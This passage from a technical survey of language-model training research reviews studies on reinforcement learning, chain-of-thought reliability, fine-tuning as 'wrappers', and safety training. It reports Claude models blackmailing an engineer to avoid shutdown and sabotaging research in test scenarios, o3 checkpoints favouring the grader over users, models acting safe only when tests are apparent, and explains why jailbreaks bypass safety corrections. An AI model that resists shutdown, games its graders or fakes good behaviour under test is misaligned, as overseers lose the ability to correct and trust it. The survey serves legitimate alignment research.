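| Model size | Trained on ordinary problems | Trained on joined pairs |
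|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Scores on standard tests also improved, so the models had learned more than the format of the joined problems. The result is good evidence that the choice of practice problems matters. It is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning created the ability to combine steps, because these models could already reason in several steps before the experiment.

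In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion about reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3 and Llama models of 4 to 32 billion parameters to write programs that combine several basic operations. The models learned to do this from supervised fine-tuning on a handful of examples that no shortcut could solve, but not from ten times as many examples that could be solved with shortcuts. Reinforcement learning maintained this ability but did not extend it to deeper combinations.

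The kind of task probably matters too. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to write simulations of bouncing objects, using six skills such as moving boxes and gravity. The model could then combine skills it had practised separately, perhaps because joining two pieces of simulation code often requires no new method. It still scored close to zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion. *Primitives and Paths* describes related work in which reinforcement learning mainly made models more reliable at carrying out familiar solutions, while weak planning stopped them from solving newer problems.

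The finding that reinforcement learning can extend reasoning beyond the base model's is partly confirmed. It holds in several models of 1 to 30 billion parameters when the model already has the component skills and the practice problems require combining them. Studies conflict over whether the model must also have seen some combinations before reinforcement learning.

### Putting reasoning data in earlier

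If reinforcement learning builds on what a model can already do, training the model on reasoning data beforehand should help. Zhang and colleagues cite two larger studies that support this. Akter and colleagues (2025) recommend front-loading, or putting structured reasoning examples into the training data early, so that later stages can strengthen the skill. Zengzhi Wang and colleagues (2025) mid-trained Llama models on structured reasoning data. Llama usually gains less from reinforcement learning than Qwen does, but after this mid-training it performed about as well as stronger Qwen models.

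The Llama result is the more informative of the two because changing how one family of models was trained largely removed a known difference between it and another. The result also offers an explanation, besides leaked test problems, for why Qwen models respond unusually to reinforcement learning. The benefit of mid-training is "partly confirmed". Mid-training helped in real models as it did in the laboratory, but the 10.8% gain applies to one kind of problem and one division of compute, so it can't be used to predict the gain in a production model.

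### Is written reasoning a mirage?

The iGSM models solved longer problems than any in their training data. But Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), who used a different generator, argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that a chain of thought reproduces patterns from the training data and fails when a problem differs even moderately from those patterns.

The generator applies two operations to short strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places further along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. A model was trained from scratch on three of the four possible two-step sequences: replace twice, replace then move, and move then replace. When asked to move twice, it got 0.01% of the problems completely right. It wrote the correct intermediate steps but then gave the wrong answer.

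In other tests, models gave the right answer after the wrong steps. A model trained only to replace and then move did this when asked to move and then replace. It could follow its old routine and still produce the correct string because the two orders always give the same result. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters. Yet a model quickly learned the missing combination when examples of it made up only about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data.

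Zhao and colleagues support their argument with a theorem. If the loss on any example lies between 0 and *B*, then with high probability

test loss ≤ training loss + 2*B*Δ + a sampling term,

where Δ measures how much the training and test data differ, from 0 to 1. This is only an upper limit. When the two sets of data do not overlap at all, as with a combination that never appeared in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2*B*. The loss can't exceed *B* anyway, so the theorem allows a model to solve every such problem or none of them. The experiments have to carry the argument.

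These results support a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. With only two operations and three combinations to learn, a network can fit the data without learning a general rule for combining operations. Models of similar design generalised well from iGSM, which contains trillions of solution patterns. How well a model generalises therefore seems to depend largely on the variety of its training data, just as a model's ability to recall a fact depended on varied biographies.

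Goedecke, in a critical blog post, objects that the model is small, with about 600,000 parameters. The revised paper partly addresses this objection by including models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and it reports similar trends after fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same letter puzzles. Using a larger model therefore doesn't by itself remove the weakness. But fine-tuning a large model on a few rigid patterns tests what it learns from that narrow data, and provides less evidence about reasoning skills from pretraining and reinforcement learning. The researchers acknowledge that their puzzles lack the richness of natural language and that they can't measure how far a test question lies from a production model's undisclosed training data.

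The weak reading of the paper is that written reasoning is less reliable on unfamiliar problems. Much of the evidence from larger models supports this, including the failures on new strategies in *OMEGA*. The strong reading is that models can only imitate reasoning they have seen. The iGSM results count against this, because the models solved most of the longest test problems even though no test problem shared a solution pattern with the training data. Yuan and colleagues' model also solved some chains of three and four functions after practising only pairs of other functions.

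In both experiments the models had already learned every component skill, so the results are compatible with the weak reading. They also leave open whether the text a model writes shows how it reached its answer. The letter puzzles show that a correct answer can follow steps that do not lead to it. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports growing doubts that the text reflects how the model reached its answer, and quotes the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who calls it "mumblings". These doubts matter most when people read a model's reasoning to detect harmful intentions, because they can't rely on the kind of check that lets a mathematician verify a finished proof without knowing how the model found it.

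## What fine-tuning changes in small and large models

Fine-tuning can stop a model from using an ability without removing that ability from the network. In experiments, small transformers learned to count one letter and were then fine-tuned to count another. They often still computed the first count internally, and a little further training made them output it again. Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters show similar signs after safety training. But the old ability survives less well when fine-tuning uses a high learning rate. Reinforcement learning can also give a model tendencies that extend well beyond a single task.

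### Capabilities and wrappers

Fine-tuning could delete an unwanted ability, make the model rely on a different one, or leave the ability in place and alter only its result. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, call this last kind of alteration a wrapper. Someone who sees only the model's answers can't tell these possibilities apart, so the paper defines a capability by what the network computes internally.

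Each input consists of an instruction and the data *x* that the instruction applies to. A capability is a function *f*, such as counting the letter "a". The model has the capability if, for every input with the right instruction, a linear readout from at least one layer gives *f*(*x*), whatever the model's final answer is. A fine-tuned model with a wrapper outputs

*g*(*f*(*x*)),

where *g* is a small change to the old result, usually in the later layers.

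The old capability is strongly relevant to a new task if some simple *g* makes it work for the new task in general. It is weakly relevant if a simple *g* makes it work only on the fine-tuning examples, because of some coincidence in them.

### A counting task with a planted shortcut

The main experiments used GPT-style networks with about 3 million parameters and six layers. A generator produced strings of the letters a, b and c from a grammar, much as in Part 1 of *Physics of Language Models*, and put an instruction in front of each string. One instruction was to count how often a given letter occurred in the last 40 positions. In one version of the pretraining data, 99.9% of these counting tasks were for a and only 0.1% for b, so the model had very little practice at counting b.

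The researchers then fine-tuned the model to count b, using strings in which b always occurred exactly once more than a. The model could get every answer right by learning to count b, or by calculating

number of a's + 1.

In the second case, *f* counts the a's and *g* adds one. A string with four a's and two b's would show which solution a model had learned, because a model that counts the b's would answer 2 and a model with the wrapper would answer 5.

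Models with almost no earlier practice at counting b did well only on test strings where the shortcut worked, as one would expect from a wrapper. Other models had more balanced pretraining, with 50% of the questions about a, 30% about b and 20% about c. They learned to count b correctly even when most of the fine-tuning strings contained the shortcut, as long as some did not. What models learned from the same fine-tuning data depended on their pretraining.

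### Recovering the old count

To find out whether the first count was still there, Jain and colleagues removed parts of the fine-tuned network. If *θ* stands for a neuron's weights and *L* for the loss on the old task, setting those weights to zero changes the loss by roughly

−*θ* · ∂*L*/∂*θ*.

The researchers removed the neurons for which this estimate predicted the largest improvement in counting a. In models fine-tuned at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability and lowered accuracy on the new task. This is good evidence of a wrapper. Removing so few neurons couldn't have created the ability to count, so the old procedure must still have been there.

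Linear probes could also recover the number of a's from the fine-tuned networks, in most settings about as well as from the original network. The pruning result shows that the network could still use this count.

The third test was reverse fine-tuning, or briefly training a fine-tuned model on its earlier data to see how fast a lost behaviour returns. Models with balanced pretraining counted a correctly again after 100 to 1,000 steps. Models for which counting a was only weakly relevant to the new task took about 3,000. A control network that had first learned to count b needed about 4,500 steps to learn to count a, and succeeded only at the higher of two learning rates.

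The gap between 3,000 and 4,500 steps is not very large. Quick relearning also doesn't prove that an ability survived intact, since people who have forgotten most of a language usually relearn it faster than beginners learn it. Reverse fine-tuning shows that something useful remained in the network, but only the pruning test shows that it was a working procedure.

Deliberately trying to remove the ability to count a's worked no better. The researchers fine-tuned some models to give the number of b's when asked for the number of a's. Reverse fine-tuning restored the correct answers about as quickly as in the other models, and probes could still find the number of a's.

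Another variation imitated jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its safety training should prevent. Three tokens all meant "count", but fine-tuning used only one of them. Afterwards, the model could no longer count *a* when the prompt contained that token. It still counted *a* perfectly with either of the other two, provided it had practised counting *b* enough in pretraining.

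### Stories without twists

Jain and colleagues also tried to remove an ability from a model that writes English. They trained a 91-million-parameter model on a version of TinyStories in which each story follows an instruction listing features such as dialogue, a bad ending or a twist. They fine-tuned it in three ways to stop it writing twists. The first used only stories without twists. The second also put the label "twist" on some of these stories, so that the model learned to ignore the label. The third put that label on stories with foreshadowing instead.

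The table shows how often the models wrote a twist, when asked for one, during reverse fine-tuning on stories with twists. The control model saw no twists in pretraining.

| Earlier fine-tuning | Learning rate | At the start | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No twists | Higher | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| No twists, false labels | Higher | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| No twists, foreshadowing relabelled | Higher | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
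| No twists | Lower | 69% | 88% | 75% | 94% |
| No twists, false labels | Lower | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| No twists, foreshadowing relabelled | Lower | 50% | 81% | 62% | 81% |
| Control | – | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

After 30 steps, the six fine-tuned models wrote twists 73% of the time on average, compared with 31% for the control. These figures are rough. Each seems to be based on only about 16 stories, since nearly all are multiples of one-sixteenth, and the GPT-3.5 model that judged the stories was 92% accurate. The models fine-tuned on stories without twists also still wrote many twists before the 30 steps, so they had less to recover. Only the models trained with false labels started as low as the control, and their small lead over it after 30 steps could be due to chance.

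The loss gives a clearer result, because when the fine-tuned models were trained again on stories with twists, their loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached. Probes on the networks' activations could also still detect whether a story contained a twist. Recognising a twist is easier than writing one, so the probes alone would not show that the models could still write them.

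### When the old ability does not survive

The learning rate made the biggest difference. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the letter-counting models at one-tenth or one-hundredth of the average pretraining rate. Probes could always recover the old count after fine-tuning at the lower rate, but they did worse at the higher rate when the old ability was only weakly relevant to the new task. The higher rate also removed somewhat more information about twists in the story experiments.

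In experiments with Tracr, fine-tuning at a high learning rate removed an ability completely. Tracr converts a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, so the researchers know exactly how the network works. They built a network that counted the a's in a string by attending to every a, then fine-tuned it to count b's at several learning rates. After fine-tuning at a rate of 0.01, a little reverse fine-tuning at 0.0001 restored the ability to count a's. That ability did not return after fine-tuning at 0.1, because the training had damaged the counting procedure itself.

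The damage done by a given learning rate also depended on the procedure the network used. Another Tracr network found the fifth-largest letter in a string by sorting the letters and then reading off the fifth. The researchers fine-tuned it to find a letter at a different rank, which in principle requires changing only the last step. At the lowest rate, 0.0001, fine-tuning changed only that step. At 0.001 and 0.01, it also disrupted the sorting, and the network did poorly on the new task. A rate low enough to leave one ability intact may therefore damage another. These figures do not apply to ordinary models, since compiled networks have unusual weights and the researchers trained them with a different optimiser.

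The claim that fine-tuning leaves capabilities in place therefore applies only to the kind of fine-tuning the paper considers, which is further training on a smaller dataset at a learning rate often 10 to 1,000 times lower than in pretraining. Such training can redirect what a network already computes but may be too weak to build something new. In the school mathematics experiments, for example, light fine-tuning failed to teach models to correct their errors.

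### Safety training in the laboratory and in Llama

A year later, *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) used synthetic data to study how models learn to refuse unsafe requests. A request like "design a bomb" combines a task with an object, and neither is unsafe by itself, since people also design bicycles and study the history of bombs. In the synthetic version, strings from two parts of a grammar stand in for the objects, the tasks replace each symbol in a string with another, and some combinations of task and string count as unsafe. In safety fine-tuning, the model learned to answer the unsafe combinations with a special "null" token and to carry out the rest as before.

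The researchers compared the weights before and after this training, concentrating on the MLPs in the last two layers. If *W* is the original table of weights and Δ*W* is the change, then an input *x* to the MLP produces

(*W* + Δ*W*)*x* = *Wx* + Δ*Wx*.

For safe inputs, Δ*Wx* was close to zero, so the layer worked almost exactly as before. For unsafe inputs, Δ*Wx* was larger and pointed in directions that *W* rarely produces, so later computations could easily separate the two kinds of input. This is much like a wrapper, because training keeps the original computation and adds a small correction for certain inputs.

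The researchers also scaled the correction by a factor *α*, giving weights *W* + *α*Δ*W*. Setting *α* = 0 gives the model before safety training, and *α* = 1 gives the fully safety-trained model. As *α* rose, the model separated safe from unsafe inputs more clearly, while its behaviour on safe inputs changed little. For the weakest of the three training methods, raising *α* above 1 made the model harder to jailbreak without making it worse at other tasks. Unlearning, another of the three methods, penalises the model for producing the unsafe answer. Despite its name, it also worked mainly by adding a correction.

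This explains how jailbreaks can succeed in such a model. Successful jailbreaks produced activations similar to those of safe inputs, so Δ*W* hardly acted on them, and the model carried out the task it should have refused.

The correction was also simple, in that a single direction accounted for about 62% of the variation among the activations for unsafe inputs after safety training, compared with 12% for safe ones. A direction is a fixed pattern across the numbers in a layer, which can be present strongly or weakly. In the same year, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction mediates refusal in language models, and Jain and colleagues describe their experiment with *α* as similar in spirit.

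To check the laboratory results, Jain and colleagues gave 500 safe and unsafe instructions to the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The activations again formed separate groups, especially in the deeper layers, and the weight changes again pointed mostly in directions that the original weights hardly used. However, they compared base models with finished chat models, so the differences include the effects of everything Meta did after pretraining, such as teaching the models to follow instructions, and not only the safety training.

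Other evidence also fits the wrapper account, including the comparison of base and post-trained models in *Represented but misread*. Several studies have found that later fine-tuning can weaken a production model's safety training even when nobody intends it to, as one would expect if refusal were a small addition to the network. The wrapper account is "partly confirmed" for safety fine-tuning because the effect appears in production models, but the tests of its cause are less thorough than those in the counting experiments.

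### Leaving knowledge out from the start

If fine-tuning mostly hides dangerous knowledge, a developer could instead filter that knowledge out of the pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that this filtering gives tamper-resistant safeguards to open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further.

The control model in the TinyStories experiment was a small example of the same filtering method, since its pretraining data contained no stories with twists. It learned to write them more slowly than most of the other models, but it had caught up after 3,000 steps. Filtering would therefore delay someone who had plenty of suitable examples, but not stop them. The delay could be much longer for a subject that requires many specialised facts, because the model would have to learn any missing facts from scratch, whereas a twist uses skills that any storyteller already has.

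A filter may not need to remove every relevant document. If removing most of them pushes a fact below Gu and colleagues' frequency threshold, the model should hardly learn it. But the threshold falls as models grow, so a filter that works for a small model may leave too many of these documents in the data for a large one.

Filtering also has drawbacks that fine-tuning avoids. The developer has to decide what to exclude before the most expensive stage of training, and the model loses the knowledge for legitimate uses too. The choice between the two methods depends partly on who can fine-tune the model. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can control this, so a wrapper may be adequate for some purposes. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control on release.

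### What reasoning models learn

Training a model to reason might also add something like a wrapper, in that the base model might already be able to check a result or try another approach, and learn only when to do so. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by trying to reproduce the difference between a base model and a thinking model. The base model wrote the text, guided by rules taken from the thinking model and by patterns in the base model's own activations that correspond to different kinds of reasoning step. If thinking models had learned only when to use existing skills, this combination should perform nearly as well as they do.

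How much of the performance it recovered depended strongly on how the thinking model was trained. Some thinking models learned through reinforcement learning and others through distillation, which here means fine-tuning on reasoning that another model wrote. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that the two methods teach fundamentally different things, so the title of their paper can't describe every reasoning model equally well. The title also doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability, which depends on the practice problems too.

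### Which alignment training generalises

Developers want safety training to teach a model more than refusals. They also want the model to behave well in situations that nobody foresaw, which a change tied to particular inputs might not achieve. In fictional test scenarios, for example, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes did things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to gaps in the safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, while the tests had the models working with software tools. In situations that the training didn't cover, the models seem to have fallen back on what they had learned in pretraining, including stories about badly behaved AI.

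In a test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. Training had apparently tied good behaviour partly to the character called Claude, much as fine-tuning in the counting experiment had affected only one of the tokens meaning "count".

The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of data and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three scenarios (blackmail, research sabotage, and framing someone for a crime).

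| Fine-tuning data | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good actions | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite | – | 19% |

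Examples of good behavior helped surprisingly little on their own, even though they closely resembled the tests. Answers that explained the reasons for acting well helped far more. In the advice data, a person faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so these conversations are much less like the tests. Yet they worked as well as 28 times as much data that resembled the tests more closely. Most of the benefit disappeared without the last step of preparing the advice data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why.

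The advice data also gave the best overall result in a broader set of automated tests. Training on dilemmas like the original tests had improved behaviour less elsewhere. The production model Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the same weakness. After Anthropic trained it on such dilemmas, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations very different from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas.

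Training on documents also helped. Before any fine-tuning on conversations, Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on generated documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. A large set of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it doesn't show whether the improvement would survive training that rewards something else. The researchers don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards.

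Earlier training can determine what models learn from fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models after pretraining, but before alignment fine-tuning, on documents about the models' intended values. Two models with identical fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on those documents. Similarly, in the counting experiments, some models learned from the same examples to count b, while others learned to count a and add one.

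There is also evidence that short training can have fairly broad effects. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten common failures, such as deception and flattery. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The best methods also reduced the failures on a test that the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger.

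Anthropic's interpretability team has had a less encouraging experience. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the successes, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their data and found large differences between them, and Chen and colleagues also report the best of many attempts. Broad improvement seems possible, but a developer can't assume that a given dataset will produce it.

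None of these studies shows whether training removed the old behaviour or only suppressed it. A change can apply in a very wide range of situations and still be easy to undo. To find out, the researchers would have to train their improved models briefly on examples of bad behaviour and measure how quickly it returned, compared with a suitable control.

### Reinforcement learning and reward-seeking

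An AI can do the right thing for the wrong reason. In a well-known example, a program was rewarded for collecting a coin in a game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Similarly, a language model in reinforcement learning might learn either to help its users or to do whatever it believes will be rewarded by the grader, the program or model that scores its answers. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards only helpful answers.

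If a model learns that its grader prefers one style of computer code and then starts to write in that style, it may be seeking reward, or it may assume that the user prefers the same style. To separate these explanations, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, changed both beliefs at once. They fine-tuned models on generated documents in which the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers wanted another. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), explains that a model's choice between the two then shows whose wishes it follows.

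The team, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, applied the method to copies of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The copies were saved at different points in a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later copies sided with the grader more often. This is direct evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen a general tendency, because the new beliefs concerned preferences that the original training had not taught. But it comes from one run, and safety training might have reduced the effect.

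Mathematical models suggest why this could happen. In *Physics of RL*, a model can earn rewards through habits that work in only one kind of task, or through reasoning about what will be rewarded, which works in all of them. If training covers more kinds of task with the same total compute, each narrow habit gets less practice, while reward-seeking still gets practice everywhere. In this toy model, reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at first, provided that the tasks are varied enough. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales. If *p* is the initial probability of reward-seeking and *N* is the number of kinds of task, this means that

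*N* ≈ *c* × *p*^(−*k*)

at the boundary, for some constants *c* and *k*. So each tenfold fall in *p* multiplies the variety needed by the same factor.

In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues published a broader framework, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, with the same prediction that more varied training at fixed compute favours strategies such as seeking reward. This poses a problem for developers, because Kutasov and colleagues found that more varied training environments made good behaviour generalise better. Both can be true, because variety favours whatever earns rewards in all the tasks. That may be good behaviour if the rewards are accurate and reward-seeking if they are not. The toy models' prediction still needs to be tested by varying the range of tasks in real reinforcement learning while keeping everything else the same.

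The state of the model before reinforcement learning should matter too. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes how a behaviour that is already common gets more chances to earn rewards, and so becomes even more common. This would give earlier alignment training a lasting influence, but a bad tendency that is common at the start could also crowd out better ones.

### How far the wrapper account reaches

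The wrapper account describes short fine-tuning at a low learning rate well, at least when the model already has an ability it can adapt to the new task. It also describes much of what safety training does to refusals in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. There is no good reason yet to extend it to all post-training, and higher learning rates damaged old abilities in the laboratory's own experiments.

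Reinforcement learning differs from the counting experiments in ways that could matter more than the learning rate. It can continue for a long time over many kinds of task, and the model trains on answers it wrote itself, so each change in its behaviour affects the data it trains on next. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that some shortcuts learned this way spread through further training or become harder to remove. For instance, models learned to appear safe only in situations that looked like tests, and sometimes their normal scores stayed the same or improved as this happened.

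A tendency that appears in many tasks could still depend on a small change inside the network. A single direction in a model's activations can affect every refusal, so one might also affect every decision about whether to please the grader. Højmark and colleagues measured what the models did but not how much of the network changed, so the wrapper account can't yet be tested for long reinforcement learning with the published evidence.

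Checkpoints of o3 from a single training run would suit such a test. Researchers could briefly train each checkpoint to follow users' wishes when these conflict with what the grader rewards, and record how many steps it needs. If reward-seeking is a wrapper, even the latest checkpoints should change back quickly, and removing a few neurons or one direction should have a similar effect. If reward-seeking has become part of how the model approaches every task, later checkpoints should need more training than earlier ones, and no small deletion should be enough.

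## Choosing an architecture in small runs and checking it at scale

Experiments with small models and synthetic tasks have correctly predicted several differences between network designs that later appeared in models of up to 8 billion parameters. The two best-supported predictions are that Canon layers, which mix information between neighbouring tokens, improve transformers, and that models with a fixed-size memory retrieve information from a passage less reliably than transformers do. However, the same researcher made these predictions and ran the main test, and an independent experiment with simpler versions of Canon layers found a smaller benefit.

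### Canon layers

In a text of the form [A] [B] … [A] [?], a model that has picked up the pair should predict [B]. Attention can't easily do this in one layer because it only uses the current and earlier positions, so the representation of the first [A] can't include the [B] after it. The usual solution takes two layers. The first copies information about [A] into the position of [B]. At the second [A], the next layer uses this information to find that position and retrieve [B].

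The copying step only moves information one place to the right. Attention compares a token with every earlier token, which is an expensive way to reach the one next door. A Canon layer does the job directly. If *h*ₜ is the list of numbers for the token at position *t*, the layer computes

*h*′ₜ = *w*₀ ⊙ *h*ₜ + *w*₁ ⊙ *h*ₜ₋₁ + *w*₂ ⊙ *h*ₜ₋₂ + *w*₃ ⊙ *h*ₜ₋₃,

where each *w* is a list of learned weights and ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. In the recommended version, the network adds this mix to *h*ₜ instead of replacing it. The general name for such a moving weighted sum is a short convolution, and "Canon" refers to the musical form in which voices repeat a melody at fixed delays. On the list-copying task in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu found that a one-layer transformer with Canon layers needed only 16 numbers per token, as few as a two-layer transformer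 without them.

The full recipe puts Canon layers at four places in every block: before attention, on attention's inputs, before the MLP and inside the MLP. In models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, they increase the parameter count by only 0.07–0.15%. A simple first implementation made each training step about 13% slower, and Allen-Zhu has since reduced the slowdown to 2–3%.

### Models with a fixed memory

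A transformer stores numbers for every token it has read and goes through all of them to process each new token, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. Linear models compress what they have read into a memory of fixed size, so each new token takes the same amount of work however long the text is.

Gated linear attention is the simplest of the three linear designs that Allen-Zhu tested. Its memory is a table of numbers, *S*. For each token the network computes a key *k*, which works like an address, and a value *v*, the content to store there. It then updates the table:

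*S*ₜ = *α*ₜ *S*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ *k*ₜᵀ.

The factor *α* makes older content fade. To look something up, the network computes a query *q* and multiplies the table by it. Ignoring the fading, the result is

*v*₁ (*k*₁ · *q*) + *v*₂ (*k*₂ · *q*) + …,

so every stored value comes back in proportion to how well its key matches the query. If two keys are similar, the wrong value leaks into the answer. A memory with plenty of room can therefore still give blurred results.

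Gated DeltaNet tries to reduce this interference. It first looks up what the memory already returns for the new key, then writes only the correction:

*S*ₜ = *α*ₜ *S*ₜ₋₁ + *β*ₜ (*v*ₜ − *α*ₜ *S*ₜ₋₁ *k*ₜ) *k*ₜᵀ.

If *β*ₜ is close to 1 and the key has length 1, looking up *k*ₜ immediately afterwards returns almost exactly *v*ₜ. Mamba2 comes from research on state-space models and uses a different update rule that depends on the current token. Both Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet also include a short convolution, much like a Canon layer on attention's inputs, and one was later added to the code for gated linear attention. This makes it hard to tell whether a linear model does well because of its memory or its convolution.

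### What the laboratory predicted

In Part 4.1, Canon layers had their largest effect on silent reasoning. On the short-name version of Depo, a chain-following task, a plain transformer scored almost zero on four-step questions, while one with Canon layers answered more than half of the eight-step questions correctly. The layers also let transformers handle about 30% more dependencies and 30% longer calculations.

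Models with Canon layers can follow chains two to four times as long. Copying information to the next position can't explain this gain, because it saves a transformer at most one attention layer. Two other results suggest that the layers change how the network learns. Putting Canon layers in the first block alone gave only a small part of the benefit, and in some runs, models with and without the layers learned one-step questions equally fast and differed only on longer chains.

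Allen-Zhu proposes that a network learns long chains by building on short ones. To follow four steps, the lower layers have to keep details that three-step questions don't need, including at earlier tokens. Corrections during training must reach those layers and tokens, and Canon layers give them a short route between neighbouring tokens. The learning curves fit this account but don't prove it. If it is right, a plain transformer could reach the same accuracy with much more training.

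Canon layers helped gated linear attention even more, raising it from one step to four. Without its built-in convolution, Mamba2 did only about as well as gated linear attention, which suggests that the convolution had contributed more than Mamba2's memory. When every design had Canon layers, gated linear attention did about as well as Gated DeltaNet on three of the five tasks and somewhat worse on the other two. Linear models stored about 40% more facts than transformers but could follow chains only a quarter to half as long.

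### A first check on real text

Part 4.1 also includes models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of web text, a common scale for university research on architecture. At this scale, the benefit of Canon layers for transformers could not be distinguished from the variation between random seeds, and most of the linear models had similar scores.

Only large effects were visible. Gated linear attention did clearly worse without any short convolution. Transformers given no information about word order did poorly, but adding Canon layers brought them up to the normal level. Linear models were worse than transformers at finding facts in a passage. No model could answer a two-step question about facts in its prompt. The check therefore supported some of the predictions but left the main one undecided, because the result would have been the same whether the layer was useless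 or the experiment was too insensitive to detect its benefit.

### The 64 larger runs

In Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu repeated the comparison with far more training. The results were public by December 2025, and the full paper followed in November 2026. It describes 64 models with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters. Sixteen are transformers with or without Canon layers, and 48 are linear models. Allen-Zhu trained them all on a trillion tokens from the highest-quality part of Nemotron-CC, except for one set of small transformers that trained on two trillion. Models of the same size had the same data order and random seed, and each design was trained at its two or three best learning rates.

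The plain models were strong baselines. On ten benchmarks, the plain 8B transformer averaged about 62.6, while a similar model that Nvidia trained with the same data and training budget averaged 60.1. Adding Canon layers raised the average to 63.6, slightly above Llama 3.1 8B at 63.2, although Llama was trained on about 15 times as many tokens. The data and tuning must explain most of how the model caught up with Llama, since the plain version was already close.

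| Transformer | Average of 13 tests, without and with Canon | MMLU, without and with Canon | Tokens saved for the same MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, 1 trillion tokens | 57.7, 58.9 | 44.5, 47.0 | 25% |
| 1.3B, 2 trillion tokens | 57.7, 58.7 | 45.5, 46.8 | 37% |
| 3B, 1 trillion tokens | 62.3, 63.8 | 53.2, 56.1 | 32% |
| 8B, 1 trillion tokens | 66.9, 67.7 | 60.6, 62.4 | 28% |

The model with Canon layers had the higher average in all eight pairs with matching learning rates. If the layers made no difference and the pairs were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 256. The pairs share data and seeds, so the evidence is weaker than that. But in every setting, the worst run with Canon layers beat the best run without them.

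The last column shows how early the model with Canon layers reached the plain model's final score. If it reached that score after *t* of *T* training tokens, the fraction of tokens saved is 1 − *t*/*T*. MMLU scores can move by two or three points between checkpoints, so one unusually high score could inflate the saving. At 8 billion parameters, smoothing the curve hardly changed the saving, which stayed between 25.5% and 28.1%. The estimates for the smallest models were much less stable.

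Allen-Zhu compared three linear models, gated linear attention, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba2, with equal parameter counts and memory sizes. In the first two, he also shrank a component that had taken up to a third of the memory layer's parameters. All three kept their built-in convolution, and half the runs added Canon layers at the other three places. Without the added layers, Gated DeltaNet beat gated linear attention by 0.4 to 1.1 points on the average of 13 tests. With them, the two were within 0.3 points at every size, and their losses were almost identical throughout training. Gated linear attention also did better than Mamba2, but the version of Mamba2 tested was modified to have half the usual number of memory layers. Allen-Zhu concludes that the more elaborate memories may do little more than mix neighbouring tokens.

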